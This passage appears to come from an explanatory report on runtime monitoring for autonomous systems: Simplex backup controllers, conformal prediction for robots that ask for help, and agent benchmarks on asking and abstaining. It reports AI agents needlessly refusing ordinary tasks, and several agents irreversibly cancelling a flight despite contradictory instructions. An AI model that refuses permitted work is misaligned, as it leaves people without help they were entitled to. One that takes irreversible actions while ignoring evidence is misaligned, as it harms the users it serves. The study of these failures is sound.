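Starting from α₁ = 0.1, the average miss rate after T steps is guaranteed to be within about 181/T of the 10 per cent target. After 10,000 steps, it must be between 8.2 and 11.8 per cent, but after 1,000 steps it could still be as high as 28 per cent. When forecasting how much the share price of the mortgage company Fannie Mae would vary during the 2008 financial crisis, the adaptive method stayed close to its target miss rate, while a fixed setting did not.

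The guarantee is weaker than the original because it covers only the average over time. An agent's ranges can miss the true value repeatedly just after a change, then make up for it later by being very wide. A larger γ makes the agent react faster but also makes the ranges less steady. The agent must also find out the true value after each prediction, which is easy for the next camera image but not for whether a customer will be happy with a hotel.

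If the same update were applied directly to an alarm, a permanently broken motor would cause the threshold to keep rising until alarms were as rare as before. A safer design would let the predicted range widen, then stop the robot when the range becomes too wide to plan with.

### Handing over to a backup controller

For physical systems, engineers often use the Simplex architecture, which *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the system. If a monitor detects danger, a switch transfers control to a simpler backup that engineers have verified. Simplex replaces the whole controller rather than correcting individual actions, as a control barrier function does.

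The backup does not need to complete the task. In Auto GCAS, an aircraft system that prevents collisions with the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

The main difficulty is switching to the backup early enough. The car in the earlier braking example needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels a metre between checks, so the backup must take over once an obstacle is less than 11 metres away. If ice halves the braking force, the stopping distance doubles and the switch comes too late. The guarantee therefore depends on the monitor's model of the conditions being correct, which is least certain when the conditions are unfamiliar.

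Later versions relax the original design. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaced advance verification of the backup with checks while the system runs. In a case study, this method provably prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands. In the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the neural network and to retrain it on what went wrong.

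A booking agent has no equivalent verified controller. The closest substitute would be a simple program that blocks payments and cancellations, saves the current state and alerts a person. This program could still do harm if it took over after the agent had cancelled the old flight but before the agent had booked the new one.

### Robots that ask

A robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave may find a plastic bowl and a metal one. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. In KnowNo, their method, a language model proposes four possible actions, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a confidence to each option. The system keeps every option whose confidence is above a threshold set from 400 calibration examples, and the robot asks for help if more than one remains.

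For example, with a threshold of 0.25, the agent would ask a question if the model gave a confidence of 0.5 to the plastic bowl and 0.3 to the metal one. For tasks with several steps, the calibration uses the lowest confidence the model gave to any correct action in the sequence.

In 50 trials of sorting toy food, a real robot arm that could ask for help succeeded 74 per cent of the time, against a target of 75 per cent. Without help, the success rate was 38 per cent. But the robot still relied heavily on help, asking for it in 58 per cent of steps and 92 per cent of trials. An uncalibrated method with the same nominal target would have asked in 87 per cent of steps.

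With a worse language model, KnowNo keeps its guarantee but the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen task, it needed help 67 per cent of the time with PaLM-2L and 86 per cent with GPT-3.5. The guarantee assumes that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks, that people answer correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen action.

### Language-model agents that should ask

Agents that work with software often fail to ask when information is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps or contradictions that the agent could resolve only by asking. Another language model played the person who knew the answers. The table shows the database results. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

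| Model | Solved with full information, % | Solved when it had to ask, % | Gaps resolved, % | Relevant questions, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 |

No model solved more than 9.4 per cent of the programming tasks when it had to ask. The scores are low partly because an agent that misses one gap fails the whole task. An agent with a 61 per cent chance of resolving each gap independently would resolve all four in a task only 14 per cent of the time.

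Most gaps become visible only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the task description but could not inspect the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61 to 11 per cent. An agent required to ask all its questions at the start would therefore miss most gaps. Reinforcement learning can improve how agents ask questions. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for relevant questions that resolved gaps, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain where it had not trained.

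### Stopping too often

An agent that asks 50 questions about five gaps may resolve most of the gaps but still take longer than a person doing the work alone. Trinh and colleagues therefore score both the share of gaps resolved and the share of questions that are relevant. If the 50 questions resolve 80 per cent of the gaps but only 8 per cent of the questions are relevant, the combined score is 14.5 per cent.

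*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for both needless and missed stops using 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair and should refuse or ask for clarification in the other, which differs by a single change to the request, the data or the tools. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore gets no pair right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of pairs right. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should complete, but only 59.1 per cent of those they should not.

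In 74 per cent of failures where the reason to stop emerged during the task, the agent had already received the relevant tool result but carried on. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. Better anomaly detection would not help an agent that ignores evidence it already has.

Claude Opus 4.7 got almost the same share of pairs right as Gemini, 59.4 per cent, but was more cautious.

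| Model | Correct when it should act, % | Correct when it should not, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 65.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.0 |

Stopping is the right response in half of the benchmark's tasks, which is probably a far larger share than in ordinary work. If it were right in only 50 of 1,000 tasks and these success rates still held, Claude would handle about 7 more of those 50 correctly but fail 133 more of the other 950. Its caution would be worthwhile only if a wrong action did about 20 times as much harm as leaving an ordinary task undone. That may be true of bank transfers, but hardly of restaurant reservations. The comparison is rough because some failures on ordinary tasks are mistakes rather than needless stops, and some agents that should have refused halted without doing harm.

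Developers can make agents more careful without making them refuse everything. Lv and colleagues' fine-tuned agent, for example, learned to refuse unsolvable tasks while still solving most of those where an error message named a replacement tool. Developers can also make each stop less disruptive by having the agent pause only the risky step. The booking agent could compare fares, fill in the passenger's details and place a free hold on a seat, then ask its question just before the non-refundable payment.
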